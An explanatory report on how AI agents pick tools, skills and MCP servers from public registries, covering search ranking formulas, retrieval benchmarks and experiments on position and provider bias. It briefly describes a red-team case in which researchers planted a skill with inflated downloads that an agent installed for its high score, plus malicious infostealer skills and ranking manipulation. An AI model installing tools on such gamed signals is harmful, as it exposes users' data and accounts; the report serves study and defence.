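# How AI agents choose software from search results: popularity, scores, descriptions and the evidence on their choices

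## How an agent gets from a request to an installed tool

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools and running software, with some independence from its user. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by example. A chatbot can draft a letter or recommend a stock, while an agent with the right tools can send the email or make the trade. What an agent can do therefore depends heavily on its tools. Developers used to choose most of these in advance, designing and testing models and tools together, according to Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025). Increasingly, agents find tools themselves. They search a public catalogue, get back a short ranked list and install one of the entries. Whether the model evaluates the software it picks or mostly relies on the search ranking is an open question.

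"Tool" here means any outside software that an agent can call or install. The simplest kind is an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. An agent might use one to get tomorrow's forecast from a weather service. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to language models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the server for GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss code. The server's tools include `get_issue` and `create_pull_request`, which let an agent read a bug report and propose a fix.

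A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Its main file is called SKILL.md. In *How OpenClaw Learns New Things*, the journalist Rocket Drew describes an agent that reviews a skill for PDF editing before it changes a PDF. A package is a bundle of code that a programmer or an agent downloads and installs with one command. npm is a public catalogue of JavaScript packages, and PyPI is the equivalent for Python. These categories overlap, since the GitHub server is distributed as an npm package and a skill can include installation steps for other software.

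Registries are public catalogues where providers publish tools and users or agents search for them. A tool's listing consists of the name, description, parameters and any counts or scores that the registry shows for it. One registry that comes up often is ClawHub, which holds skills and plugins for OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents.

### The size of the catalogues

Neither people nor agents read these catalogues in full before choosing. Afsar (2026, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*) scanned the official MCP Registry twice in the summer of 2026 and found it growing by about 195 servers a day. The entry counts for the other MCP directories below come from *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), and the figures for the skill registries come from Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026, *Under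 the Hood of SKILL.md*).

| Catalogue | What it lists | Entries | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | MCP servers | 16,548 | 14 July 2026 |
| Official MCP Registry | MCP servers | 24,135 | 22 August 2026 |
| Glama | MCP servers | 61,213 | 2026 |
| MCP World | MCP servers | 45,340 | 2026 |
| MCP Market | MCP servers | 30,136 | 2026 |
| MCP.so | MCP servers | 17,858 | 2026 |
| LobeHub | skills | 288,000 | May 2026 |
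| skills.sh | skills | 91,000 | May 2026 |
| ClawHub | skills | 64,000 | May 2026 |
| SkillsDirectory | skills | 36,000 | May 2026 |

The rows can't be added to get a total, because one server can be listed in several directories. Tounoussi and colleagues merged entries that shared a source-code address and still had 78,302 candidate server projects in June 2026, some of them probably false positives. There are even more individual tools. Stein had already collected 177,436 from GitHub and the Smithery registry by February.

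The figure for skills.sh is the most out of date. It was 91,000 in May, but in September 2026 the all-time counter on the site's front page, Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, stood at 1,522,971. It is unclear whether the two numbers count the same thing, so the difference may not all be four months' growth.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user tells an OpenClaw agent to "manage my email and calendar", and the agent has no tool for either.

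The agent first writes a search query. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* overview gives the example `openclaw skills search "calendar"`. If the agent chooses "outlook" instead, it may get a different list of results. Anything the user wanted that the agent leaves out of the query has no effect on the ranking.

ClawHub then ranks the skills in its catalogue for that query. Each result's score combines similarity in meaning, matches on the name and a small boost for popularity, according to OpenClaw's *HTTP API* documentation. The results exclude skills that moderators have hidden.

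Only the top-ranked results, called the shortlist, enter the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it produces its next step. Microsoft reported in 2025 that performance generally fell as developers gave a model more tools, by up to 85% for some models, which is a practical reason to keep the shortlist short. OpenAI at the time capped developers at 128 tools and suggested fewer than 20. Newer models probably cope better, as Microsoft expected, but some kind of search step is hard to avoid with catalogues of this size. As a result, the model cannot choose a tool ranked below the cut, however good the tool is.

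Now the model picks. Researchers at the security company Silverfort gave their own OpenClaw agent almost exactly this request, a skill for managing email and calendar tasks. In Silverfort's *Hijacking trust*, the agent chose a skill and explained that it had the highest score. (The researchers had planted that skill and inflated its download count.)

Installation takes one more command, `openclaw skills install`, followed by the publisher's name and the skill's. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* reference, OpenClaw looks up the registry's security verdict before downloading a community skill and refuses releases marked malicious or blocked. If a release is only marked as needing review, OpenClaw prints a link to the audit and continues. By default, OpenClaw puts the files in a skills folder inside the agent's workspace.

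Even after installing a skill, the agent may not have read it. Skills use what Saha and colleagues describe as progressive disclosure, in which the model first gets only metadata, mainly the name and description, and loads the full SKILL.md when a task calls for it. This saves context, but it also means the agent usually reads the instructions only after it has chosen the skill and is about to follow them.

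MCP servers work a little differently. A configuration file lists the servers, and the agent's host program connects to each of them when it runs. Each server then supplies every tool's name, description and parameter schema (a formal description of the inputs the tool accepts). Whenever the model needs a tool, it reads the descriptions and schemas to select one. So there are two choices, first of a server and then of a tool on it, and there can be less information for the first. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected all 72,606 version records in the official MCP Registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions in them, because the registry's format has no place for them. An agent using only that registry would have to choose a server without seeing a list of its tools.

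### What reaches the model, and what does not

According to Silverfort, the model in OpenClaw selects a skill based on its name, slug, summary and score. The slug is the brief identifier in a skill's web address, such as `gifgrep`. The only other fields in the search response that OpenClaw documents are the version number, the date of the last update and the publisher. The publisher writes the name, slug and summary. The registry provides the score as a single number (0.123 in the documentation's sample), without showing how it was calculated.

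The search response doesn't include the skill's code, test results or any record of how often the skill fails. ClawHub holds the files, and according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, a full listing also includes the changelog, counts of downloads, installs and stars, and the state of the security scans. An agent could fetch much of this with another request before installing the skill, and OpenClaw has a `verify` command that prints the scan verdict, but the agent would have to think of checking. Further requests to the registry would probably not reveal failure rates, since neither the search response nor the description of the full listing mentions them.

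Afsar's study gives the best idea of how often a listed tool fails to run, although it covers MCP servers and not skills. He drew 400 servers at random from those in the official registry that run locally and come as npm packages, and tried to start each one once, without making repairs or supplying passwords or keys. Only 195 (48.8%) completed the opening exchange with his test program. Another 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable. The remaining 150 (37.5%) did not start, although they looked like any others in the catalogue. A second attempt might have started some of them, so 48.8% is a minimum. The sample also covers only one type of server, which made up less than a third of the registry.

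None of the 2,766 tools on the servers that did run had a fatal error in its parameter schema, but 58.8% lacked the optional annotations that indicate, before a call, whether a tool only reads data or might destroy it.

When the Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched the official registry, it described the contents as "self-reported information" from the people who maintain the servers, for other catalogues to build on.

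### Popularity, score and semantics

Often several tools on a shortlist could do the job. Microsoft's researchers examined 1,470 MCP servers and found a tool named exactly "search" on 32 of them, and many more tools with similar names, such as `web_search` and `search_web`. Tools that can all do the requested task are interchangeable, in the sense that none is the wrong choice, so the agent has to choose between them on some basis other than ability.

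An agent might choose a tool by popularity, treating downloads, installs or GitHub stars as a sign that other people found it good. It might choose by search score, the number the registry uses to order its results. Or it might choose by semantics, judging from the listing whether the tool fits the task. If a user wants Outlook meetings moved, for example, the agent has a reason to pass over a skill whose summary mentions only Google Calendar, even if it has a high score and many downloads.

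In ClawHub's search these grounds overlap, because the score already includes the other two. It measures closeness in meaning, a mechanical version of the semantic judgement, by comparing number vectors that represent the two texts, and then adds popularity. A person browsing the site sees a download count beside each skill and can discount it. The documented search response has no such field, so an agent can't separate popularity from the rest of the score. An agent that picks the highest score therefore leaves the weighing of relevance against popularity to the registry.

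Delegating the choice to the registry can make sense, because the registry has compared the query with the whole catalogue while the model has only a handful of summaries. If the ranking is sound, the top result will often be a reasonable pick. But delegation is hard to tell from agreement, because a model that reads every summary carefully and settles on the first result leaves the same trace as a model that reads only the score. Silverfort's agent cited the score, but that is one case, and a model's explanation of its choice is weak evidence of what caused it. Distinguishing delegation from agreement requires changing the order or the score while keeping the descriptions the same, and checking whether the choice changes.

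Instructions can also lead an agent to favor popular tools. The most-installed entry on skills.sh in September 2026, with 3.5 million installs, was `find-skills`, a skill for finding other skills. A copy at Open Skill Index tells the agent not to recommend anything "based solely on search results" and to verify quality first. The first check it lists is the install count, with a preference for skills that have at least 1,000 installs. An agent that follows these instructions checks the ranking using the same kind of signal that helped produce it, since Vercel's *Documentation* for skills.sh says that the site's leaderboard orders skills by install data.

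### What depends on the choice

A poor choice of tool matters more to users when the tool can do more. Stein sorted MCP tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the model, such as by sending an email or editing a file. Using downloads as a proxy for use, he found that the last group's share grew from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A poor tool with permission to send and delete mail can do damage that is hard to undo, while a poor calendar reader wastes some time. Skills run on behalf of the agent's user, often with that user's full access.

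Providers want a place on the shortlist because it brings installs. ClawHub advises publishers in its documentation to put the terms people will search for into a skill's display name, summary and tags. This is good practice for any catalogue, but it also shows that much of what the model reads is written by publishers, who gain when their skills are picked. Where the ranking takes installs or downloads into account, each time a skill is picked makes it slightly more likely to be picked again.

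Attackers can exploit the same openness. Anyone whose GitHub account is old enough can publish on ClawHub, subject to automated scans and to moderation after publication. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June on a batch that included two infostealers for Apple's macOS, programs that collect passwords and other private data. Saha and colleagues cite an audit by the security firm Snyk that found critical issues in 13.4% of the skills it examined on ClawHub and skills.sh, and a separate study that found vulnerabilities in 26.1% of its sample. These percentages do not give the odds that a given install will go wrong, because the samples differ and a vulnerable skill is not necessarily malicious. Vercel does not guarantee the quality or security of every skill on skills.sh and encourages people to review skills before installing them. When an agent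 installs a skill unsupervised, that review happens only if the agent does it.

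## How a registry search ranks tools

A registry search ranks tens of thousands of listings for one short query without running any of the software. Most searches compare the query with each listing by words, meaning or both. ClawHub also adds a bonus for popularity.

### Matching words

The usual method for keyword search is BM25 ("Best Match 25"), a formula that gives a listing points for each query word it contains and adds them up. A word that few listings contain earns more points than a common one, so in a catalogue of skills a match on "Outlook" is worth much more than a match on "manage". Repeating a word helps, but less each time, and a long listing earns less per match than a short one. For a single word the formula is:

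points = rarity × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the listing, and L is the listing's length divided by the average length. The setting k controls the effect of repetition, and b controls the effect of length. OpenClaw Tutorials, an anonymous guide, gives their defaults in OpenClaw's memory search as 1.2 and 0.75. With those values and a listing of average length, one occurrence multiplies the rarity by 1, two by 1.38 and ten by 1.96. The multiplier never reaches 2.2, however often the publisher repeats the word. In a listing twice the average length, a single occurrence multiplies the rarity by 0.71.

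BM25 ranks tools poorly when users and publishers choose different words. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a query about "time dilation" and a tool whose description uses the name `reflect_notes`. On that collection of tools, BM25 ranked the right one first for 33% of queries, while a small model that compares meanings did so for 60%.

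Ranking also depends on where the search splits words. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub splits names at punctuation, so a search for "map" matches `personal-map` more strongly than `amap-jsapi-skill`, where "map" is only part of "amap".

### Matching meanings

A registry compares meanings with an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector). The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The registry computes a vector for every listing in advance. When a query comes in, the registry computes the query's vector and looks for the listings whose vectors are closest to it.

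The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For vectors of length 1, it is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose the vectors had only two entries and the query was (0.8, 0.6). A listing at (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and one at (1, 0) would have 0.80. Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more, and a person usually can't say what any single entry means.

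ClawHub uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small as its embedding model, according to the README in a copy of its code on GitHub, which contrasts this kind of search with "brittle keywords". But the model compresses the query and the listing separately, so small differences that matter a lot to the user can get lost. For example, a request about Outlook may match a Google Calendar skill almost as closely as it matches an Outlook skill.

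### Combining the two

Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the results, as Cloudflare's *AI Search now has hybrid search and relevance boosting* (2026) describes. One common way to merge them is reciprocal rank fusion, which Darling, in *Get AI-Ready With Erik*, explains as a sum of each document's reciprocal ranks, adjusted by a constant. With the constant at its usual value of 60, a listing's score is:

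score = 1 / (60 + rank by meaning) + 1 / (60 + rank by keywords)

A listing ranked first by keywords and thirtieth by meaning scores 1/61 + 1/90, or about 0.0275. One ranked fifth on both lists scores 2/65, or about 0.0308, so it ranks higher. The method uses only each listing's position, so how far the first result was ahead of the second in either search has no effect.

The alternative is to add the scores themselves. This keeps the margins, but the part with the larger range of values then has more influence on the order.

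Some registries also use popularity, which is reasonable because text similarity can't distinguish a widely used package from an abandoned one with a similar description. A change described in *internal/postgres*, part of the code behind the Go programming language's package search, added popularity to the ranking by meaning because obscure packages had been crowding well-known ones out of the results.

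### What popularity is worth in ClawHub's score

Saha and colleagues modelled ClawHub's ranking in May 2026 with a formula that adds the scores:

score = lexical match + vector similarity + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The lexical match measures shared words, and the vector similarity measures closeness in meaning. Adding 1 to the downloads keeps the logarithm defined for a skill with no downloads. Saha and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm. The natural logarithm is more likely, because ClawHub's search code is in TypeScript, where the standard log function is the natural one. The base matters quite a bit, so the table gives both versions.

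| Downloads | Bonus, natural logarithm | Bonus, base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 579 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 100,000 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

Saha and colleagues found the average of 579 in a random sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills. With the natural logarithm, each doubling of downloads adds about 0.055, whether from 500 to 1,000 or from 50,000 to 100,000.

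Suppose a user wants to move Outlook meetings, and two skills match the query's words equally well. Skill A has a vector similarity of 0.60 and 579 downloads, for a total of 1.11. Skill B has a similarity of only 0.40 but 20,000 downloads, for a total of 1.19, so it ranks first. If B's similarity were 0.30, its total would be 1.09 and A would rank first. B ranks first as long as its similarity is less than 0.28 below A's, because 0.28 is the gap between their download bonuses. With a base-10 logarithm, that gap would be only 0.12, and A would rank first in both cases.

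A skill can make up for a similarity deficit of d if it has about e^(d/0.08) times as many downloads as its rival. It needs 1.9 times as many for a deficit of 0.05, 3.5 times for 0.10 and 12 times for 0.20. Two calendar skills may well differ by less than 0.10, so popularity could often determine the order of close competitors. It is much less likely to lift a PDF-editing skill above a calendar skill in a search for calendar tools.

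The download bonus grows fastest over the first few downloads. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that half of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June 2026 had at most 515 downloads, while the top tenth received 46.93% of all downloads. Under the formula, a skill with 515 downloads has a lead of 0.50 over a brand-new one, which is hard to overcome with a closer match in meaning alone. But the first ten downloads add 0.19, about as much as going from 2,000 to 20,000, so a new skill can catch up quickly, whether its downloads are real or faked.

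A match on the name can raise a tool's score far more than any of this. In *How I Got 12 Number One Rankings on ClawHub in 5 Days*, Zhang, who publishes video-editing skills, reports scores he logged from ClawHub's search in March 2026. His skill with the slug `auto-caption` scored 3.099 for the query "auto caption", while another of his skills, which had the same function but a brand name as its slug, had stayed at about 1.7. The second skill would need roughly 40 million times as many downloads as the first to make up the difference of 1.4. These are one publisher's observations, and he had a commercial interest in the rankings, but a small error in the logs would not explain so large a difference.

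The formula also describes the ranking at only one point in time. In *ClawHub Just Changed Its Search Algorithm*, Zhang traced a sudden loss of rankings to a code change on 22 March that made the search look for an exact match on the slug before anything else. An earlier copy of OpenClaw's documentation named downloads as the source of the popularity bonus and didn't mention a limit. The current version refers more broadly to engagement and describes the bonus as "log-scaled and capped", without giving the weight, the base or the cap. If the cap is low, the 20,000 downloads in the example would earn less than 0.79. The documentation also describes relevance as stronger than popularity, which fits Zhang's scores for name matches, but popularity could still decide the order of skills with similar text.

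### How often the search finds the right skill

A sensible ranking formula can still miss what the user needs. *SkillRet* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026) builds a large test of this from 16,129 public skills. Language models wrote requests that needed one, two or three particular skills, without naming them. Automatic filters and human reviewers then removed requests that gave away the skill or didn't really require it. *SkillRet* sets aside 10,123 skills for training search models, so the test covers 4,392 requests over the other 6,006.

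The table shows the share of needed skills that appeared in the top ten and the share of requests for which all the needed skills appeared there.

| Search method | Needed skills in top ten | Requests with all needed skills in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 59.4% | 44.6% |
| bge-large-en-v1.5, an embedding model | 64.4% | 48.3% |
| harrier-oss-v1-0.6b, the best general embedding model tested | 76.2% | 61.6% |
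| SkillRouter-Embedding-0.6B, an earlier model trained for skills | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| SkillRet-Embedding-8B, trained on this benchmark's training set | 93.3% | 88.1% |

The keyword method BM25 did better than two of the smaller embedding models in the test. Larger models aren't always better either, since a Harrier model with 270 million parameters outperformed one from another family with 7 billion. Training on the task made the largest difference. Search results also got much worse as requests became more complex. An off-the-shelf model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, put the needed skill in the top ten for 83.8% of requests that needed one skill, but found all the needed skills for only 1.8% of requests that needed three. With extra training, the same model reached 92.1% and 42.1%.

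Most of the information useful for ranking was usually in a few sentences of the request. When Kang and colleagues masked the most important sentence in each request, the trained model's ranking quality fell by 29%. An agent that summarises its user's request into a search query could easily drop that sentence.

It's not clear how well these scores apply to a live registry. The test requests had a median length of about 170 words, whereas an agent searching ClawHub might just type "calendar". The test also counts only particular skills as correct, although others might do the job. Kang and colleagues looked for equivalent skills and corrected the answer key, which raised the scores by an average of 3.3 points but didn't change the ranking of the 19 methods.

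### Letting the model run the search

A model can also search several times, changing its query after reading the results. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 and a collection of 34,198 real skills. The tasks came from SkillsBench, a benchmark that includes hand-written skills for each task. Liu and colleagues mixed those skills into the collection and measured what share of them appeared in the top results.

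The direct search used the task description as a single query. In the other conditions, Claude wrote its own queries, inspected the candidates and selected a final list.

| Search | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, by meaning | 38.1% | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| Run by Claude, keywords only | 24.1% | 26.6% | 27.5% |
| Run by Claude, by meaning | 56.8% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Run by Claude, hybrid, names and descriptions | 57.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
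| Run by Claude, hybrid, full text as well | 57.3% | 65.5% | 68.3% |

Using the same search by meaning, Claude raised the share of needed skills in the top five from 47.0% to 63.1%. This is some evidence that the model can add its own judgement to the ranking, although the test doesn't separate the effects of better queries and better filtering. Adding keywords to the search made almost no difference. The best version still left out about a third of the needed skills.

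Claude solved fewer tasks as a result. It solved 51.2% when it was given the handwritten skills directly, but 40.1% when it had to find them in the full collection. When Liu and colleagues removed the handwritten skills from the collection, Claude solved 38.4%, only 3.0 points more than with no skills. In that condition, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 did slightly worse with retrieved skills than with none.

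Running the search through a model also costs money, because every query and every list of candidates uses tokens. In *SkillSeek*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a fixed procedure could do as well. In their procedure, an embedding model first compares the query with every skill and keeps the closest 20. Then a second model, a reranker, reads the query together with each of the 20 candidates and returns the best five. Reading the two texts together can catch details that separate vectors lose, but it is slower than comparing ready-made vectors, so the reranker processes only 20 skills.

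Yang and colleagues ran 89 SkillsBench tasks with Qwen3.5 as the agent and Liu and colleagues' collection as the catalogue. Their score gives partial credit for partly solved tasks.

| Method | Mean score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 0.352 | $27.41 |
| BM25 | 0.420 | not given |
| Two stages, default reranker | 0.409 | $27.54 |
| Two stages, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | 0.442 | not given |
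| Search run by the model | 0.417 | $39.43 |
| Search run by the model, plus rewriting of the skills | 0.442 | $51.30 |

So a fixed search scored 0.442, the same as the most elaborate model-run search. The $27.54 cost is for the fixed search's default version, which scored 0.409. The version that scored 0.442 uses a different reranker, but it also runs on an ordinary processor without paid tokens, so its total cost was probably similar.

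The tie is less certain than it looks, because each result comes from one run and Yang and colleagues treat differences below two percentage points as noise. They also had to rebuild Liu and colleagues' method, and on a smaller catalogue the rewriting step made their version perform worse, though it had improved the original. The rewriting step can also combine two partly relevant skills into a new one, which a fixed search can't do. The evidence supports a fixed search as a default that needs little compute, but it doesn't settle which method is better on hard cases.

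The two studies also report different results for keyword search. In SkillSeek, BM25's top five results included 39.1% of the needed skills, slightly more than the embedding model's did before reranking. Claude's keyword searches found only 26.6%. Part of the gap might be because Claude wrote its own queries, while Yang and colleagues measured their figure without an agent.

A registry search has to rank a useful skill high as well as find it. Yang and colleagues report that their agent committed to the first result on roughly 65% of tasks. The commercial reranker Voyage rerank-2.5 most often placed a needed skill in its top five (72.2% of tasks), yet the agent scored slightly lower with it than with the best open-source reranker. The 65% doesn't measure blind trust, since an agent may take the first result because it agrees with the ranking, but it does make the top place much more valuable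 than the other four.

### How long the shortlist should be

A shortlist that is too short may leave out the right tool, and the model then can't choose it. The right tool is probably on a very long list, but so are more wrong options that the model could confuse with it. Long lists also use more tokens. Repantis and colleagues estimate about 200 tokens for each tool description, so a list of 100 would use 20,000 tokens before the model started on the request.

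They tested lists that vary in length with the query. A small program reads down the ranked results and decides after each one whether to stop or continue. They trained it with a reward that is zero if the list misses the right tool and log₂(N/K) if it contains it, where N is the number of tools in the catalogue and K is the number on the list. With 370 tools, a list that contains the right tool earns 8.5 points if it has one entry, 6.2 if it has five and 2.9 if it has 50. Each doubling of the list's length lowers the reward by one point, because a random list twice as long would be twice as likely to contain the right tool.

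Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to pick exactly one tool from each list, for 120 test queries. BM25 provided the ranking.

| List | Average length | Right tool on the list | Claude picks it when it is there | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one tool | 1.0 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always five tools | 5.0 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Overall, the fixed list of five did slightly better than the adaptive list because it included the right tool more often. When only queries for which the right tool was on the list are counted, the adaptive list scored higher, at 93.1% against 87.1%. That comparison favours the adaptive list because it tended to miss the right tool on harder queries, which then dropped out of its average. The gap was wider on the 23 queries where BM25 had ranked the right tool second to fifth. Claude picked it 76.8% of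 the time from adaptive lists that contained it and 60.9% of the time from lists of five, but the adaptive lists contained it for only 62.3% of those queries.

Extra options can hurt even on a short list. When Liu and colleagues added distracting skills to the handwritten ones, bringing the total to five, Claude's success rate fell from 51.2% to 43.5%. The share of attempts in which it loaded all the handwritten skills fell from 49% to 31%. Yang and colleagues saw a much smaller effect when they varied how many results their search returned. The agent scored 0.340 with one skill, 0.360 with three or five and 0.369 with ten, differences that are mostly within the noise. Longer lists may do less harm with skills than with other tools because each skill adds only a name and a short description until the agent loads it. However, loading all 192 skills from a small catalogue into the agent's context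 raised token costs by 59% and left the score the same as with no skills.

For some queries, no reasonable cut-off is enough. In another test by Repantis and colleagues, with tools from a catalogue of 3,251, a fixed list of five contained the right tool for 64.7% of queries and a list of 20 for 77.3%. When the right tool ranked between sixth and twentieth, too low for the list of five, the adaptive search went a little deeper but found it in only 16.7% of cases.

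An agent given a bad shortlist could search again, as Claude did in the SkillsBench test, or do the task without a new tool, but it would first have to notice that nothing on the list fits. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (Su, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,400 problems with a collection of 26,262 skills. Agents tried to load a skill at nearly the same rate whether or not the right one was among the results. They were also no more likely to load one for problems they couldn't solve alone than for problems they could. Loading rates varied widely between models, and the larger models were not consistently more selective.

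## How models choose between interchangeable tools, and what list order does

When all the tools on a shortlist would do the task equally well, the model's pick shows what else it relies on. In experiments so far, models have relied partly on the text of the listings and, when the listings were nearly the same, mostly on their order.

### Five APIs for the same job

In *BIASBUSTERS* (2025), Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues from the University of Oxford and Microsoft tested this with real APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. They started from common tasks such as translation and weather forecasting and used an embedding model to find APIs with similar listings. GPT-4 flagged any API that couldn't do the same task as the others, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. This left 10 groups of five APIs. For each group, GPT-4 also wrote 100 requests that all five APIs could answer,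 and the researchers removed any that favoured one provider.

In each trial, the model read a request and five listings, reasoned briefly and called at most one API. The researchers ran every request five times, rotating the list by one place each time, so every API appeared once in each position. That made 500 choices per group and 5,000 per model, and they repeated the whole procedure three times.

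Rotating the list shows whether a model favors a particular API or the first position. The model will keep choosing the same API in the first case and pick a different one after each rotation in the second.

### Distance from an even split

If a model had no preference among five equivalent APIs, each would get about 20% of the choices. Blankenstein and colleagues measure how far the real shares are from this with the total variation distance:

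distance = ½ × (|p₁ − 1/K| + |p₂ − 1/K| + … + |p_K − 1/K|)

Here K is the number of options and p₁ to p_K are their shares. Suppose five APIs get 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5% of the choices. Their differences from an even share of 20% are 0.40, 0, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15. These add up to 0.80, and half of that is 0.40, so 40% of the choices would have to go to a different API to make the split even. The maximum with five options is 0.80, when one option gets every choice.

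They calculate the distance for the shares of the five APIs (provider preference) and again for the shares of the five list positions (position effect). A model that always picked the same API would score 0.80 on provider preference and 0 on position effect, because that API appears equally often in every position. A model that always picked the first listing would score 0 on provider preference and 0.80 on position effect.

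| Model | Provider preference | Position effect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

All seven models were far from an even split on at least one measure. DeepSeek had the largest position effect. If its choices beyond an even split all went to the first-listed API, it picked that API about 70% of the time.

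Within a group of interchangeable tools, a stronger preference for one provider mostly went with a weaker preference for a list position. In the geocoding group (turning addresses into coordinates and back), every model concentrated on a single API. In the language identification group, choices were spread more evenly. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models fall back on position when no API clearly stands out. Some of the trade-off is arithmetic, since a choice that depends entirely on the provider can't also depend on position. But a model that chose at random would score close to zero on both measures, and none of the seven did, so the conclusion seems consistent with these figures.

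These models are old by now, ranging from GPT-3.5-turbo, first offered in 2023, to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp from autumn 2025. Size seemed to help, as the larger Qwen3 models had lower averages. Raising GPT-3.5's temperature from 0 to 2, which makes its output more random, helped a little, lowering its average from 0.350 to 0.285. Rewording the system prompt changed which APIs GPT-3.5 favoured but didn't even out its choices.

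Five of the seven models tended to favour and avoid the same APIs, with GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA as the exceptions. A provider that does badly with one model will therefore often do badly with others. *AgentProv* (2026) uses differences in tool preference to identify which family a model belongs to, which seems to conflict with this result. But its equivalent tools had descriptions of matching length and structure, in random order. Real listings differ more, and models probably respond to many of those differences in the same way. Without them, the remaining differences between models' choices may come mostly from how each family was trained.

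### Why a model prefers one API

Blankenstein and colleagues looked for the causes in three ways, first by recording seven features of each API, including its age, its number of parameters, how many promotional words its listing used and how close its descriptions were in meaning to the requests. Closeness in meaning was the best predictor, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. The correlation between an API's share and the similarity of its own description to the requests was 0.41 for Qwen, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. Of the 21 correlations tested, only those for Qwen and Gemini pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance, and about one in 21 would pass by chance.

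A linear model with all seven features explained from 14% (GPT-4.1 mini) to 39% (ToolLLaMA) of the variance in the shares. With only 50 APIs, seven random features would explain about 14% on average, so the lower figure means very little. Random forests, a more flexible method, often predicted worse than a constant guess.

Changing the listings gives better evidence because it tests causes directly. The researchers replaced parts of the listings with random text and measured the total variation distance between the APIs' selection shares before and after. For Gemini, scrambling the descriptions of all the APIs and their parameters moved the shares by 0.450. Scrambling only the most popular API's description moved them by 0.419, and swapping it with the least popular API's description moved them by 0.338. Changing only the names had smaller and less predictable effects. The results also varied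 a lot between groups of APIs. In one group, the swap reversed which of the two APIs was chosen more often, while in another it hardly changed their shares.

Gemini's choices became more lopsided when the descriptions were removed, even though it then had less reason to prefer any API. Their distance from an even split rose from 0.365 with the original listings to about 0.42 or 0.43. Gemini was therefore relying on something other than a description of what the APIs do.

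Scrambling the parameter descriptions alone had the least effect. However, *WHICH METADATA MATTERS FOR LLM TOOL SELECTION IN MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) found that changing the parameters' names and grouping had larger and more consistent effects than changing the server name, the tool name or the description. When two email tools differed only in whether the address field was called `to` or `recipient_id`, the `recipient_id` tool got 1 to 10% of the choices across five models, probably because `recipient_id` sounds like an account number and the user had given an email address.

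The third possible cause is familiarity. Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million more tokens of text that kept mentioning one language-identification API and repeating its listing. The API's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, but only to 12.8% by the end. So exposure in training can make a model choose a tool more often. But the final share was still below an even share of 20%, so the repeated mentions didn't overcome whatever had made the model choose this API so rarely before.

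### The pull of first place

The APIs on RapidAPI had different listings, so the models could always choose by something other than list order. Other researchers have removed nearly all of the differences. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two copies of the same tool. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, did the same with GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance. Wang's earlier exploratory trials used more models and two neutral descriptions. In August and September 2026, Li and colleagues tested five models from that year on pairs of tools for placing a purchase order. The tools in each pair differed only in the server's or the tool's name.

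| Experiment | Models | Picks of the first-listed tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 80% (second tool: 14%) |
| Faghih and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 77% (second tool: 0%) |
| Wang, main study | GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4-mini | about 86% |
| Wang, exploratory | DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4-mini | 80–97% |
| Wang, exploratory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% |
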